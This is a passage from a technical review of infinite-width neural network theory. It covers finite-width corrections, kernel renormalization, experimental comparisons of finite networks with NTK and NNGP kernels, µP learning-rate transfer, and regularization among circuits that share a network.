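This helps explain why Naveh and colleagues found the 1/N correction to be negligible both when P is very small and when P is large, a result they call surprising. When there are few examples, the sum has few terms. When there are many, the kernel can learn Δ from the training set, so it subtracts nearly what the first term adds. This cancellation may not occur on a hard target, because it depends on the kernel being able to learn the functions involved.

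### Data over width

An expansion in 1/N treats P as fixed, which could make it inaccurate because the correction includes a sum over triples of training examples. Li and Sompolinsky found a replacement for the expansion in two-layer linear networks when P and N grow in proportion. The derivation below follows Helias and colleagues.

With the identity as activation, the network is f(x) = Σ wᵢ (vᵢ·x), where each output weight wᵢ has prior variance 1/N and each entry of vᵢ has prior variance 1/d. Hold the output weights fixed. The outputs are then jointly Gaussian with covariance q × C(x, x′), where C(x, x′) = x·x′/d and

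q = Σ wᵢ²

is the squared length of the list of output weights. The other details of the output weights have no effect on this covariance. Under the prior q is close to 1, with a spread of about √(2/N), so the finite network is a Gaussian process whose kernel has a slightly uncertain overall scale.

Training data change the odds of different scales. Up to a constant, the log-posterior of q for large N is

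−½ yᵀ(qC + κI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(qC + κI) − (N/2)(q − log q).

The data enter through the first two terms, whose size is about P. The last term comes from the prior and has size N. If P stays fixed while N grows, the prior term dominates and q = 1, which recovers the NNGP. If P grows in proportion to N, the data and prior terms are comparable in size, and the most probable q moves away from 1.

In the limit κ → 0, with C invertible, setting the derivative to zero leaves a quadratic equation:

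q² − (1 − P/N) q − (P/N) ν = 0, with ν = yᵀC⁻¹y / P.

Here ν measures the size of the labels relative to their expected size under the prior, so ν = 1 gives q = 1 at every P. If ν = 4, q is 1.03 at P/N = 0.01, 1.23 at P/N = 0.1 and 2 at P/N = 1, and it approaches 4 as P/N grows. The output weights then have a larger norm under the posterior than under the prior, which makes large labels more likely. Physicists call this kernel renormalization, because the network predicts like a Gaussian process with kernel qC in place of C. At positive κ the equation for q is more complicated, but q is still the only unknown.

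The effect on predictions is smaller than one might expect. The average prediction with kernel qC and ridge κ is

k(x)ᵀ (C + (κ/q)I)⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the values C(x, xⱼ), so rescaling the kernel amounts to dividing the ridge by q. If κ is close to zero, the average prediction doesn't change at all, and only the uncertainty around it is multiplied by q. (Helias and colleagues caution that the calculation ignores fluctuations of q, which in certain settings have a sizeable effect on the statistics of the predictions.)

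In a nonlinear network, the length of the output weights no longer captures everything, and theorists have extended the idea in two ways. Pacelli and co-authors keep the NNGP kernel of the nonlinear network and derive a self-consistent scale for it. This makes nonlinear activations tractable at P proportional to N, where the plain 1/N series breaks down. Seroussi, Ringel and others instead let the whole kernel adapt to the labels, so that two inputs with the same label can become more similar while other pairs do not. The notes by Helias and colleagues derive both approaches and show how they are related.

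For parities, the counting bound still applies to a rescaled kernel, because multiplying by q doesn't change the space that its predictions span, but it doesn't apply to a kernel that adapts to the labels.

### Fluctuations around the feature-learning limit

The results above assume standard scaling, where feature learning is itself a finite-width correction. Bordelon and Pehlevan instead start from the mean-field limit and study gradient descent, so their results don't depend on the posterior. They track the kernels and predictions throughout training and collect them in a list Q. As with the layer kernels of Lauditi and colleagues, the probability of Q is exponential in N. Here it is e^(N×S(Q)), and the maximum of S is the infinite-width solution. Near that maximum, S is approximately quadratic, so the fluctuations of Q are approximately Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/N. The curvature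 of S determines the constant of proportionality.

The simplest case is a lazy network trained on one example with label y. If its kernel has the value λ, the training error after time t is y e^(−λt). At finite width λ varies a little between initializations, and differentiating with respect to λ shows that the variance of the error is

y² t² e^(−2λt) × Var(λ).

The variance of the prediction on a training input rises, peaks at t = 1/λ, and returns to zero as the network fits the label. The prediction on a new input keeps some variance permanently.

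With feature learning, the kernel also changes during training, and in two-layer networks this reduces the final variance. A rough explanation is that a kernel that starts too small leaves larger errors, which move the hidden weights further and enlarge the kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked their predictions against 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, each trained on a single example, and the measured variances matched closely. In deeper networks, feature learning can raise the peak variance of the training error, but it still makes the kernels less noisy relative to their size. Networks that learn more features therefore tend to be closer to their own infinite-width limit, which gives some support to premise 2 in the regime that matters most.

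The width needed for the infinite-width theory to hold again depends on the number of training examples, P. When a two-layer linear network is trained on mutually orthogonal inputs, it learns only along the direction of the label vector y if it is infinitely wide. At finite width N, it also makes random errors along the other P − 1 directions. Each direction contributes a variance of order 1/N, so together they add about P/N to the training error, while the shift in the average prediction stays of order 1/N. The leading-order theory therefore fails when P becomes comparable to N.

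Averaging many networks removes the variance but leaves the shift in the average. In a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, finite width slowed even the averaged predictions, and terms beyond 1/N became visible at widths of about 100 and below.

The full theory is also hard to use in practice because the matrix that describes the fluctuations has a number of entries proportional to T⁴P⁴, where T is the number of time steps and P is the number of examples. For 100 steps and 100 examples, that is about 10¹⁶ entries.

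### Depth, width and data together

The infinite-width approximation gets worse with greater depth and with more data. Hanin and Jiang study Bayesian deep networks in which the depth L, width N and number of training examples P are all large, and find that the ratio LP/N controls the combined effect.

A rough argument gives the same ratio. Passing P inputs through one random layer of width N perturbs their P × P kernel by a random matrix with relative entries of size about 1/√N. A random P × P matrix with entries of that size stretches some directions by about √(P/N). The perturbations from L layers are independent, so their squares add, and the total is about √(LP/N). For example, a network with N = 4,000, L = 10 and P = 400 has L/N = 0.0025 and P/N = 0.1, which are both small, but LP/N = 1. With 50 layers of width 10,000 and a million examples, LP/N is 5,000.

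To first order in LP/N, the result resembles the two-layer linear case. With κ = 0, the posterior acts like a kernel method whose kernel depends on the training data. Its average prediction is the same as in the infinite-width limit, and its variance is multiplied by

1 + (ν − 1) LP/N.

If we set L = 1 and expand the quadratic equation for q in powers of P/N, we get exactly this expression, so two quite different derivations agree where both apply.

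The calculation also shows when the data favour depth. Hanin and Jiang test whether the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the prior gives to the observed labels, rises with LP/N. For linear networks it never falls at first order. For ReLU-type networks with perpendicular inputs of equal length, the first-order change has an extra term proportional to (Σy)² − Σy², which is negative if the labels add up to zero. Depth can then lower the evidence if the nonlinearity is strong. This makes sense because ReLU layers make perpendicular inputs more alike, so the prior gives more probability to similar labels.

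These results are rigorous, but the networks are somewhat unusual. Hanin and Jiang "shape" the activation, bringing it closer to the identity as the network grows so that the signal survives many layers. They assume fewer examples than input coordinates. They also take L and N to infinity before P, and they don't prove that another order would give the same answer. Most importantly, their conclusions about predictions hold only to first order, and a first-order expansion is uninformative at LP/N = 5,000.

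### What a correction series cannot repair

Naveh and Ringel expect perturbative corrections to work only where the Gaussian process is already a reasonable approximation, and they give an example where it isn't. In their example, a linear convolutional network applies the same weights to each of M input windows, which contain S numbers each. The corresponding Gaussian process loses this weight sharing and needs about M × S examples. The finite network should need only about C(M + S), where C is the number of channels in the network that generated the labels. With M = S = 100 and C = 1, that is about 10,000 examples for the Gaussian process and 200 for the finite network. Naveh and Ringel predicted the network's behaviour by summing the cumulants of every order and solving for the shift self-consistently. Their predictions matched their experiments clearly better than those of a purely perturbative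 theory.

The advantage in this example is polynomial, but on parities the gap between a fixed kernel and a network that learns features can be exponential. A 1/N series around the Gaussian process cannot close it, and the counting argument about kernels extends to show why. Take one hidden layer under standard scaling. At order 1/N, the corrected average prediction is a combination of the functions K(·, xᵢ) and U(·, xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ). The labels affect the coefficients, now in a nonlinear way, but the functions themselves depend only on the training inputs. There are at most P + P(P + 1)(P + 2)/6 of them, so the mean squared error, averaged over all parities of k coordinates, is still at least

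1 − (P + P(P + 1)(P + 2)/6) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is again the number of such parities.

For d = 30 and k = 15, this correction lowers the minimum number of examples for halving the error from 78 million to about 770. For d = 300 and k = 150, however, the minimum is still more than 10²⁹. The correction slows the growth of the bound from almost 2^d to roughly 2^(d/3). Adding the 1/N² term brings in the sixth cumulant, which depends on five training inputs at a time, and slows the growth further to roughly 2^(d/5). At any fixed order, the required number of examples remains exponential in d.

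The bound is also generous because it allows a correction of any size. The Gaussian process predicts almost zero on such a parity, so the correction would have to supply nearly the whole answer. A term with a factor of 1/N can do that only if its coefficient is of order N, and then there is no reason to expect the next term to be smaller. An expansion around the mean-field limit has a better starting point, because the infinitely wide mean-field posterior already learns parities from polynomially many examples and the corrections only have to adjust its predictions.

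## Measured comparisons of finite and infinite networks

Ratios such as L/N and P/N give only a rough idea of how wide a network needs to be, because the formulas behind them leave out much of what practitioners do during training. Experiments test premise 2, that practical widths are close to the limit, more directly, but they measure three separate kinds of closeness, in average loss, in individual predictions and in internal representations. Two image classifiers with the same 90% accuracy could disagree on as many as a fifth of the images. Even if they agreed on every image, their hidden layers could work differently.

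### Fixed kernels against finite networks on CIFAR-10

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite networks with two fixed kernels, the NNGP and the NTK, on the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. One architecture was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, and differed only in the last step, where one flattened the final activations into a list and the other averaged each channel over the whole image. To match the kernel formulas, they trained all the networks to minimize squared error with a small constant learning rate (the size of each gradient step). Computing one kernel for the averaging network took about 1,200 GPU hours.

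The test accuracies below are for finite networks under the NTK's scaling, without weight decay.

| Architecture | One network | 64 networks averaged | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 61% | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, averaged | 81% | 85% | 77% | 78% |

Averaging the predictions of 64 fully connected networks closes the accuracy gap with the kernels, so a single network does worse mainly because its predictions depend on its random initialization. A single convolutional network with average pooling beats both kernels, and an ensemble of them does better still. With 512 channels, this architecture is not close to the fixed-kernel limit, even in average accuracy.

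Common training choices made the finite networks differ more from their kernels. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas adding a ridge to the NTK formula amounts to pulling them towards their initial values, so the two lead to different solutions. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the flattened network's accuracy from 61% to 76%, well above its kernels. When Lee and colleagues also used a large learning rate and added shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, it reached 86%, while the best kernel with such copies reached 73%. Even the fully connected network then beat its kernel, by 69% to 62%.

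Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy on shifted test images. When an image shifts, the activations of a convolutional layer shift with it, but in the fixed-kernel limit this property provably has no effect on the flattened network's output. The wide flattened network lost accuracy as quickly as the fully connected one, roughly as expected from the limit. A version with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. The same architecture can therefore be close to the kernel limit or far from it, depending on its width and training.

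### Narrower Bayesian networks

The finite networks in that comparison were trained by gradient descent. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) instead sampled the posterior of finite networks with a Markov chain method, so their comparison of finite and infinite width doesn't depend on whether training resembles sampling. They used six regression datasets with at most 1,000 examples each and networks of up to 256 hidden neurons under standard scaling. The networks with one hidden layer usually predicted best at 8 to 16 neurons, and their predictions got worse as they grew wider.

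This happens because the posterior of a narrow network averages over many possible kernels and gives more weight to those that suit the labels. As the width grows, these kernels become nearly identical, so reweighting them has little effect. To check that this was not due to capacity, Pleiss and Cunningham also studied deep Gaussian processes, which replace each neuron with a random function. These models can represent essentially any function at any width, so widening them adds no capacity. They performed best at a width of 1 or 2.

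Pleiss and Cunningham trained ordinary networks with Adam and fixed weight decay, without augmenting the data. On the MNIST digits, accuracy peaked at a width of around 1,000 under stronger weight decay, but wider networks lost little or no accuracy when weight decay was almost absent. On CIFAR-10, residual networks of 8 and 14 layers did best with between 500 and 1,000 channels.

These results support premise 2 for the NNGP on small datasets, since a few hundred neurons bring the posterior close to its limit. They also show why one might not want a network near that limit. Pleiss and Cunningham note that their findings would not apply to infinite-width constructions that avoid a fixed kernel, so the findings are not evidence against mean-field scaling.

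### Three practical predictions of the NTK

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tests three of the useful consequences that would follow if practical networks were close to the NTK limit.

Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the outputs, provably converges fast if the NTK has no zero eigenvalue on the training set and the output gradients ∇f barely change near the initial weights. On a toy problem with 16 examples, a width of about 500 was enough for the first condition. A shallow network failed the second even at a width of ten million. One theoretical reason is that the relevant change shrinks only as N^(−1/6), where N is the width, so halving it takes a network 64 times as wide. A ten-layer residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the required threshold by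 many orders of magnitude. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so these failures remove the guarantee of fast convergence but don't show that convergence is slow.

Wenger and colleagues studied uncertainty using bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. The algorithm adds a bonus to actions whose rewards are uncertain, and NTK theory gives a formula for the bonus's size. With three-layer networks of width 100 and 1,024, the formula gave such large bonuses that the algorithm explored almost all the time, and it often did no better than choosing at random. A small constant bonus worked best. This is limited evidence against the kernel approximation because the formula comes from a worst-case bound, which could be very loose even if the network were fairly close to a kernel method.

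Continual learning provides a more direct test. A network in the lazy regime should forget less of an earlier task when it trains on a new one, because its weights hardly move. As expected, in two-layer networks trained on rotated MNIST digits, forgetting decreased and the relative movement of the weights approached zero as width grew. Ten-layer residual networks forgot less with width only when Wenger and colleagues stopped training early. When they trained the networks to convergence on each task, forgetting did not decrease with width, and the weights still moved a long way at widths beyond those in common use, so these networks were not lazy. Wenger and colleagues excluded feature-learning limits from their study.

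### The same widths under a different scaling

A network can be far from one infinite-width limit and close to another. Vyas and colleagues showed this with four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using NTK and mean-field scalings that gave exactly the same network at width 128. Under NTK scaling, wider networks learned more slowly and their kernels adapted less to the labels. Under mean-field scaling, the loss and the kernels converged at much smaller widths. Mean-field scaling keeps the rate of feature learning constant as width increases, which removes one large source of change.

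The main experiments used the maximal update parameterization (µP), which extends mean-field scaling to architectures such as transformers by setting each layer's initialization and learning rate separately. The models were 18-layer residual networks trained on images and a four-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103. Most of the training used fresh data at every step.

A width of about 512 was nearly enough to match the infinite-width average loss on ImageNet during four passes through a million heavily augmented images. A constant plus a power of the width N fitted the late training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 extremely well, which supports the existence of a limit. But the exponents depended on the task and differed clearly from −1. The 1/N corrections of Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore don't describe these networks late in training, even though the expansion starts from the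 right kind of limit.

Predictions on individual inputs also converged. Vyas and colleagues tracked the output for the correct answer on particular test images and masked words, and found that its root-mean-square distance from the output of their widest network fell steadily with width. Averaging several networks removed part of the disagreement, but on the harder tasks the average prediction also changed with width, and an average of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network.

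They traced this shift in a simpler case, three-layer lazy networks learning a quadratic polynomial. The kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast the network learns along each direction, were almost the same at every width. But the directions changed, and in narrower networks more of the target lay along directions that the network learns slowly.

To compare representations across widths, Vyas and colleagues measured the distribution of inputs to neurons, the kernels of hidden layers, and the attention matrices, which record how much a transformer draws on each word when it processes another. In the image networks, the distributions started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, but they still agreed across widths. As width increased, the kernels and attention matrices approached those of the widest network.

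Two networks can have the same kernel but different neurons. Suppose a layer represents two features, u and v. One network could have a neuron for each, while another has neurons that compute (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. For any two inputs, with feature values (u, v) and (u′, v′), the kernel contains the same sum, uu′ + vv′, in both networks, so comparing kernels can't show whether each feature has its own neuron.

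Networks of different widths behaved less alike when they trained on the same data many times. On a fixed set of 200,000 images, differences in training loss persisted at the largest widths, although differences in test error nearly vanished. On 50,000 images with noisy labels, some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. These results are relevant to Bayesian theorems, which also usually concern a fixed training set. Vyas and colleagues caution that they tested the limit at a fixed training time, so their results do not cover training runs that get longer as networks get wider.

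### Cross-entropy and learning rates that theory ruled out

Most practitioners use standard parameterization rather than µP. Every layer starts with weights of typical size 1/√N, and all weights share one learning rate, which is tuned again for each model size. Earlier infinite-width theory predicted that the hidden layers of such networks stop learning features if the learning rate shrinks like 1/N, and that training becomes unstable if it shrinks more slowly. Yet in practice the best learning rates often shrink only like 1/√N, and these networks do learn features. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, attribute the discrepancy to the choice of loss function.

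In one SGD step with a learning rate proportional to N^(−α), each output weight changes by about N^(−α). These N changes are aligned, so together they change the output by about N^(1−α). The gradient for a hidden weight has an extra factor of 1/√N from the output weight above it, so the N weights that feed a hidden neuron change its input by about N^(1/2−α).

| Network with N = 10,000 | Change in a hidden neuron's input | Change in the output |
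|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| α = 1/2 | 1 | 100 |

With α = 1/2, the hidden layers learn at a rate that doesn't depend on width, but the outputs grow like √N. This destabilizes training under squared error because the gradient is proportional to the error. An output that misses by 100 produces a large update, which overshoots by even more.

Classifiers and language models usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The network computes these probabilities from its raw outputs, called logits. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct answer, and just the predicted probability for any other answer. This slope always lies between −1 and 1, so large logits do not enlarge the next training step.

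Haas and colleagues prove that when 1/2 ≤ α < 1, the logits diverge with width while the activations and gradients remain stable. They call this regime controlled divergence. If α is below 1/2, the activations diverge too. The proof covers fully connected networks trained by SGD for a fixed number of steps. Their experiments show similar behavior with Adam and in GPT-style transformers.

They also ruled out two rival explanations. The first was that weight updates in real networks don't align with the activations as closely as the theory assumes, which would make large learning rates safer. In a transformer, the alignment often weakened during training, but after about 2,000 batches it still hardly depended on width. The second was that an early spike in the loss moves the network into a flatter, more stable region. In a two-layer linear model under standard parameterization, the learning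 rate still had to shrink like 1/N for this mechanism to work.

This result is evidence against the fixed-kernel limit as a description of ordinary classifiers, and it gives them a different infinite-width limit in which features are learned. In the new limit, the hidden activations settle to a stable scale but the logits do not. The result also adds a condition to premise 1. The Gaussian-process formulas assume Gaussian noise and hence squared error, and a limit derived for squared error may not apply to a model trained with cross-entropy.

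Haas (2025), in *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks*, concludes that infinite-width predictions hold at moderate widths, but only if the analysis includes every relevant part of training. One of his examples is sharpness-aware minimization, which aims for flat regions of the loss by perturbing the weights before computing each gradient. He proves that under µP, with a single perturbation size for the whole network, only the last layer of a wide network is effectively perturbed. Perturbing the other layers effectively requires a separate scaling rule.

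### Hyperparameter transfer

The main practical use of μP is to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes the conjecture that this works because of feature learning in the infinite-width limit. If the curve of final loss against learning rate converges as N grows and has a clear minimum, the best learning rate also converges. The converse doesn't hold, since the minimum could stay in place while the predictions and representations kept changing. Transfer is therefore evidence about average loss but provides little evidence about the other two claims.

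Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, weaken even that inference. They point out that the derivation of µP assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity, but practical runs take many more steps than there are neurons in a layer. The derivation also assumes a fixed dataset and complete alignment between updates and activations. Hyperparameter transfer works well even though none of these assumptions holds.

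Kalra and Barkeshli compared standard parameterization with µP in GPT-style models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. The two parameterizations differed in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Most of µP's advantage came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. A hidden neuron adds up N inputs, so its weights need a learning rate proportional to 1/N. The embedding layer only looks up a list, but standard parameterization reduces its learning rate by the same factor. Removing that factor made training much smoother and transfer nearly as good as in µP, while reducing the embedding layer's learning rate in µP brought the instabilities back.

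This shows that good transfer can't confirm the whole µP limit. It isn't evidence for the fixed-kernel limit, though, because the repaired recipe still shares µP's learning-rate rule for hidden layers. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) provides similar evidence from mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. Transfer was similar under full µP and under a simplified rule with no theoretical guarantee of feature learning. Under both, the best learning rate rose slightly with width.

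The choice of optimizer can also affect how well hyperparameters transfer across widths. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), which trained transformers on 100 million tokens of web text, hyperparameters transferred better under µP than under standard parameterization. But for several optimizers that rescale each gradient matrix as a whole, the best learning rate kept rising with width, and the features changed less late in training. The drift in the best learning rate therefore coincided with a measurable difference in how the hidden layers behaved across widths. Applying these optimizers separately to blocks of fixed size 128 restored good transfer and reduced the late-training decline in feature change.

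*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that µP transfer works mainly early in training unless one also adjusts weight decay. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak learning rate transfers across widths under µP, but longer runs need a smaller one. The paper scales the peak rate by the inverse cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate. As in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, training length matters as well as width.

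A learning rate can also fail to transfer when depth changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) took the learning rate from a small CIFAR model with width 128 and depth 12 and used it to train larger models on ImageNet. It worked well for wider models of the same depth, but a substantially deeper model underfitted. This was a harder test than µP was designed for, because the dataset changed along with the size. Still, the rate worked on the new dataset at the original depth, which suggests that depth was the main problem. The theory behind µP covers only width.

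## Emergent regularization

Infinite-width theory usually fixes a task and then takes the width N to infinity. A language model has a fixed width and learns many tasks at once, such as completing common word pairs, copying phrases from earlier in a text and counting days of the week. Premise 3, that finite width adds only small and smooth corrections, could fail in such a network. The network may have as many tasks as neurons, so a correction proportional to the number of tasks divided by N might not be small, even though it is smooth.

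### Circuits that share a network

Vaintrob starts from a deliberately simplified picture of a network as many small circuits running in parallel, where each circuit is the set of neurons and weights that carries out one subtask. If a network learned a single simple circuit under mean-field scaling, the mean-field equations should predict its weights. But we can't describe a network with many circuits by adding up such solutions, because the circuits share resources. Vaintrob names two of these resources, weight norm (the sum of the squared weights) and entropy (the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that perform the task).

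He expects many circuits to regularize one another, putting each under much stronger pressure towards small weights than it would be alone. In his example, circuits running in parallel under standard scaling each behave as if they were alone under mean-field scaling. If he is right, the fixed-kernel limit can be the wrong model even for a network that uses the scaling the limit assumes.

This is a conjecture. Vaintrob deliberately leaves "shared resource" vague, and he expects some circuits to stay in the Gaussian-process regime. There is also a gap between the conjecture's two halves, since stronger regularization alone doesn't produce mean-field behaviour. Mean-field scaling also needs a ridge κ that shrinks like 1/N; otherwise, a network with one output settles near the zero function. So competition between circuits would have to strongly penalize weight norm while leaving each circuit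 worth learning.

### Regularization from other sources

Several other effects have similar names. Weight decay is an explicit penalty whose strength the practitioner chooses, and it doesn't change with the number of tasks the network learns. An optimizer can have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

Entropy regularizes a network even when it has only one task. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues make this point in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) by replacing the Gaussian prior on each weight with a uniform prior of the same variance, which leaves the infinitely wide network's kernel unchanged. A uniform prior doesn't penalize large weights within its range, so the preference for some functions must come from the number of weight settings that produce them.

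Fixed-kernel theory has a further effect called the effective ridge. Split the kernel into independent directions with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, measured over the distribution of inputs. Ringel and colleagues show that, averaged over training sets, the kernel method learns a fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + κ_eff/P)

of the target along direction k, where the effective ridge κ_eff solves

κ_eff = κ + Σ λₖ κ_eff / (κ_eff + Pλₖ), with k running over all directions.

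A direction is learnable if Pλₖ is much larger than κ_eff. Each unlearnable direction adds nearly its whole eigenvalue to the sum. The training set can't determine the function along these directions, so they act like extra label noise on the learnable ones.

For example, suppose ten eigenvalues equal 0.09 and another 10,000 equal 0.00001. With 100 training examples and κ = 0, the equation gives an effective ridge of about 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the small eigenvalues. The method learns 99% of the target along the ten directions with large eigenvalues and about 1% along the others. The derivation assumes that prediction errors are approximately Gaussian across inputs, which is more plausible when the inputs have many dimensions.

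In both the effective ridge and Vaintrob's proposal, one part of a problem adds regularization to another. But the effective ridge occurs in a kernel method that learns one task and has no hidden neurons to share, and it shrinks as P grows. Finding an effective ridge in a network is therefore not evidence that the network's circuits compete.

*How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* describes an effect that does require feature learning, for targets that depend on only a few input coordinates. Under Langevin training, the effective regularization differs between coordinates, and the weights on relevant coordinates become very different from those on the other coordinates. A fixed kernel can't reproduce this. This effect, too, arises within a single task.

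### A budget or a price

A small calculation shows what weight norm would have to be like for circuits to compete for it. Suppose K circuits use separate weights, and a circuit of norm b has loss c/b. If the total norm can't exceed B, the best division gives each circuit B/K. An extra unit of norm would then reduce a circuit's loss by about

cK²/B².

Economists call this a shadow price. Each circuit ends up with the weights it would have if it were alone and had a weight decay penalty of that size per unit of norm. With c = 1 and B = 10, the penalty is 0.01 for one circuit and 1 for ten, so regularization becomes a hundred times stronger with the same training settings.

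However, weight decay adds a fixed penalty λ per unit of norm rather than limiting the total norm. Each circuit therefore minimizes c/b + λb, which gives b = √(c/λ) regardless of how many other circuits there are, and the total norm grows in proportion to K.

The same objection applies to entropy. If the circuits use separate weights and their losses add up, the posterior is a product with one factor for each circuit, so each circuit has the same distribution it would have alone. Circuits can therefore regularize each other only if a shared constraint, shared neurons or interference connects them.

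Weight decay can regularize the circuits for rare tasks more strongly even when circuits don't compete. The training loss of a language model is an average over tokens. If a circuit matters for one token in a thousand, its contribution to the average is c/(1000b), and minimizing c/(1000b) + λb gives a norm about 32 times smaller than if the circuit mattered for every token. Relative to the circuit's own loss, weight decay is a thousand times stronger. This effect is dilution, not competition, because removing the other circuits while keeping the same text would not change it. A test for competition therefore has to rule out dilution.

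Shared neurons connect circuits, but they can also reduce the squared weights required for each task. Suppose K outputs all use the same feature at strength 1. A neuron reads the feature through an input weight w and passes it to output k through a weight aₖ, with aₖw = 1. If each output has its own neuron, the squared weights sum to at least 2 per output, or 2K in total. With a single shared neuron, the sum is w² + K/w², which can be as low as 2√K. For 100 outputs, that is 20 instead of 200. Circuits that use the same feature therefore reduce the pressure on each other, and only conflicting requirements could increase it.

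### Many outputs on the same neurons

For shared neurons, we can calculate the effect of the other tasks exactly. Take a network with one hidden layer, standard scaling and D outputs:

fₖ(x) = (1/√N) Σ aₖᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running over the neurons and k from 1 to D.

If we hold the hidden weights fixed, the D outputs are independent Gaussians with the same covariance. Averaging over the output weights as before, with the same table K_w of activation products, leaves

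posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × det(K_w + κI)^(−D/2) × exp( −½ Σ yₖᵀ(K_w + κI)⁻¹yₖ ),

where yₖ lists the training labels for output k. With D = 1 this is the earlier formula at γ = 0.

One neuron changes K_w by about 1/N. The data now enter through D outputs, so they change the log-probability of that neuron's weights by about D/N. To see the form of this change, let z list the neuron's activations on the training inputs, and write R for (K + κI)⁻¹ and rₖ for R yₖ. The neuron's log-probability changes by

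(1/2N) Σ (rₖ·z)² − (D/2N) zᵀRz.

The first term has the same form as the mean-field pull towards the remaining errors, ½(r·z)², except that each output contributes 1/N as much. If P, κ and D are fixed, both terms vanish as N grows, and the hidden layer keeps its prior distribution. If D grows in proportion to N, both terms remain of order one, so the hidden layer adapts to the labels even under standard scaling. With 10,000 neurons, D/N is 0.001 for ten outputs and 1 for 10,000 outputs.

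The second term comes from the determinant, which was negligible in the mean-field network with one output. It favours small activations because a neuron with large activations makes all D outputs more variable under the prior, which spreads the probability over more possible labels. This term grows with the number of outputs, whatever their labels are, so it is the closest match to emergent regularization in this calculation.

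The first term can cancel it, though. If the products yₖyₖᵀ average to K + κI, so that the labels are as large as the prior predicts, the two terms add up to zero. An even simpler case shows what happens otherwise. Take the identity as activation, a single training input and κ close to zero. Let q be the average squared activation of the hidden neurons, which is 1 under the prior, and let v be the average squared label. For large N and D, the most probable q solves

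q² − (1 − D/N) q − (D/N) v = 0.

This is the equation for the scale of the two-layer linear network's output weights, with D in place of P and v in place of ν.

| D/N | q if the labels are twice the expected size (v = 4) | q if they are half the expected size (v = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.27 |

Large labels make a hidden layer's activations grow, and small labels make them shrink. Having many outputs gives the labels more influence over the layer relative to the prior, so it adds extra regularization only when the labels are smaller than the prior predicts.

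*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2020) derives the corresponding result for deep linear networks with many training inputs. When N is much larger than D, every hidden layer's kernel stays close to the input kernel. When N is much smaller than D, the last hidden layer's kernel approaches the matrix of label products. With one hidden layer and N = D, the kernel is a geometric mean of the two, which agrees with the values 2 and 0.5 in the table.

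This supports part of Vaintrob's proposal. Under standard scaling, a network with about as many outputs as neurons leaves the fixed-kernel regime, and the pull on each neuron is as large as under mean-field scaling. But the connection comes entirely from the shared neurons. It doesn't involve a budget of weight norm, because the prior applies the same penalty to every output weight.

Each output still contributes a term of order 1/N, and only the sum over all outputs is large. Neurons shift towards a feature that thousands of outputs need, but if every output needs a different feature, the sum may not favour any of them. Under mean-field scaling, one output is enough to change the hidden layer, so the calculation does not show that each circuit behaves as it would alone under that scaling.

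The kernels of trained networks can also adapt for other reasons. Aitchison trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and compared its kernels with those of the corresponding infinite network. Their correlation was about 0.5 in the early layers and fell almost to zero at the top, where the trained kernel instead resembled the table of label products. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so D/N is unlikely to explain this. Another possible explanation comes from Aitchison's linear theory, in which the shape of the learned kernels no longer depends on width if one finds the most probable weights instead of sampling from the posterior. Minimizing a loss with weight decay is closer to finding the most probable weights than to sampling.

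### Interference between sparse features

Circuits with different outputs can also disturb each other if their signals pass through the same neurons. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) study this in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, using a 2022 model by Elhage and co-authors. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. The errors stay small if few features are active at a time.

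*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calculates how interference depends on the number of features. Suppose that on average E out of n features are active in each input. The critical width grows like E log(n/E) when E is large but still much smaller than n. For a million features with a hundred active at a time, that is roughly 900, up to a constant factor. Well above the critical width, the total loss over all features is proportional to

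E² log(n/E) / N.

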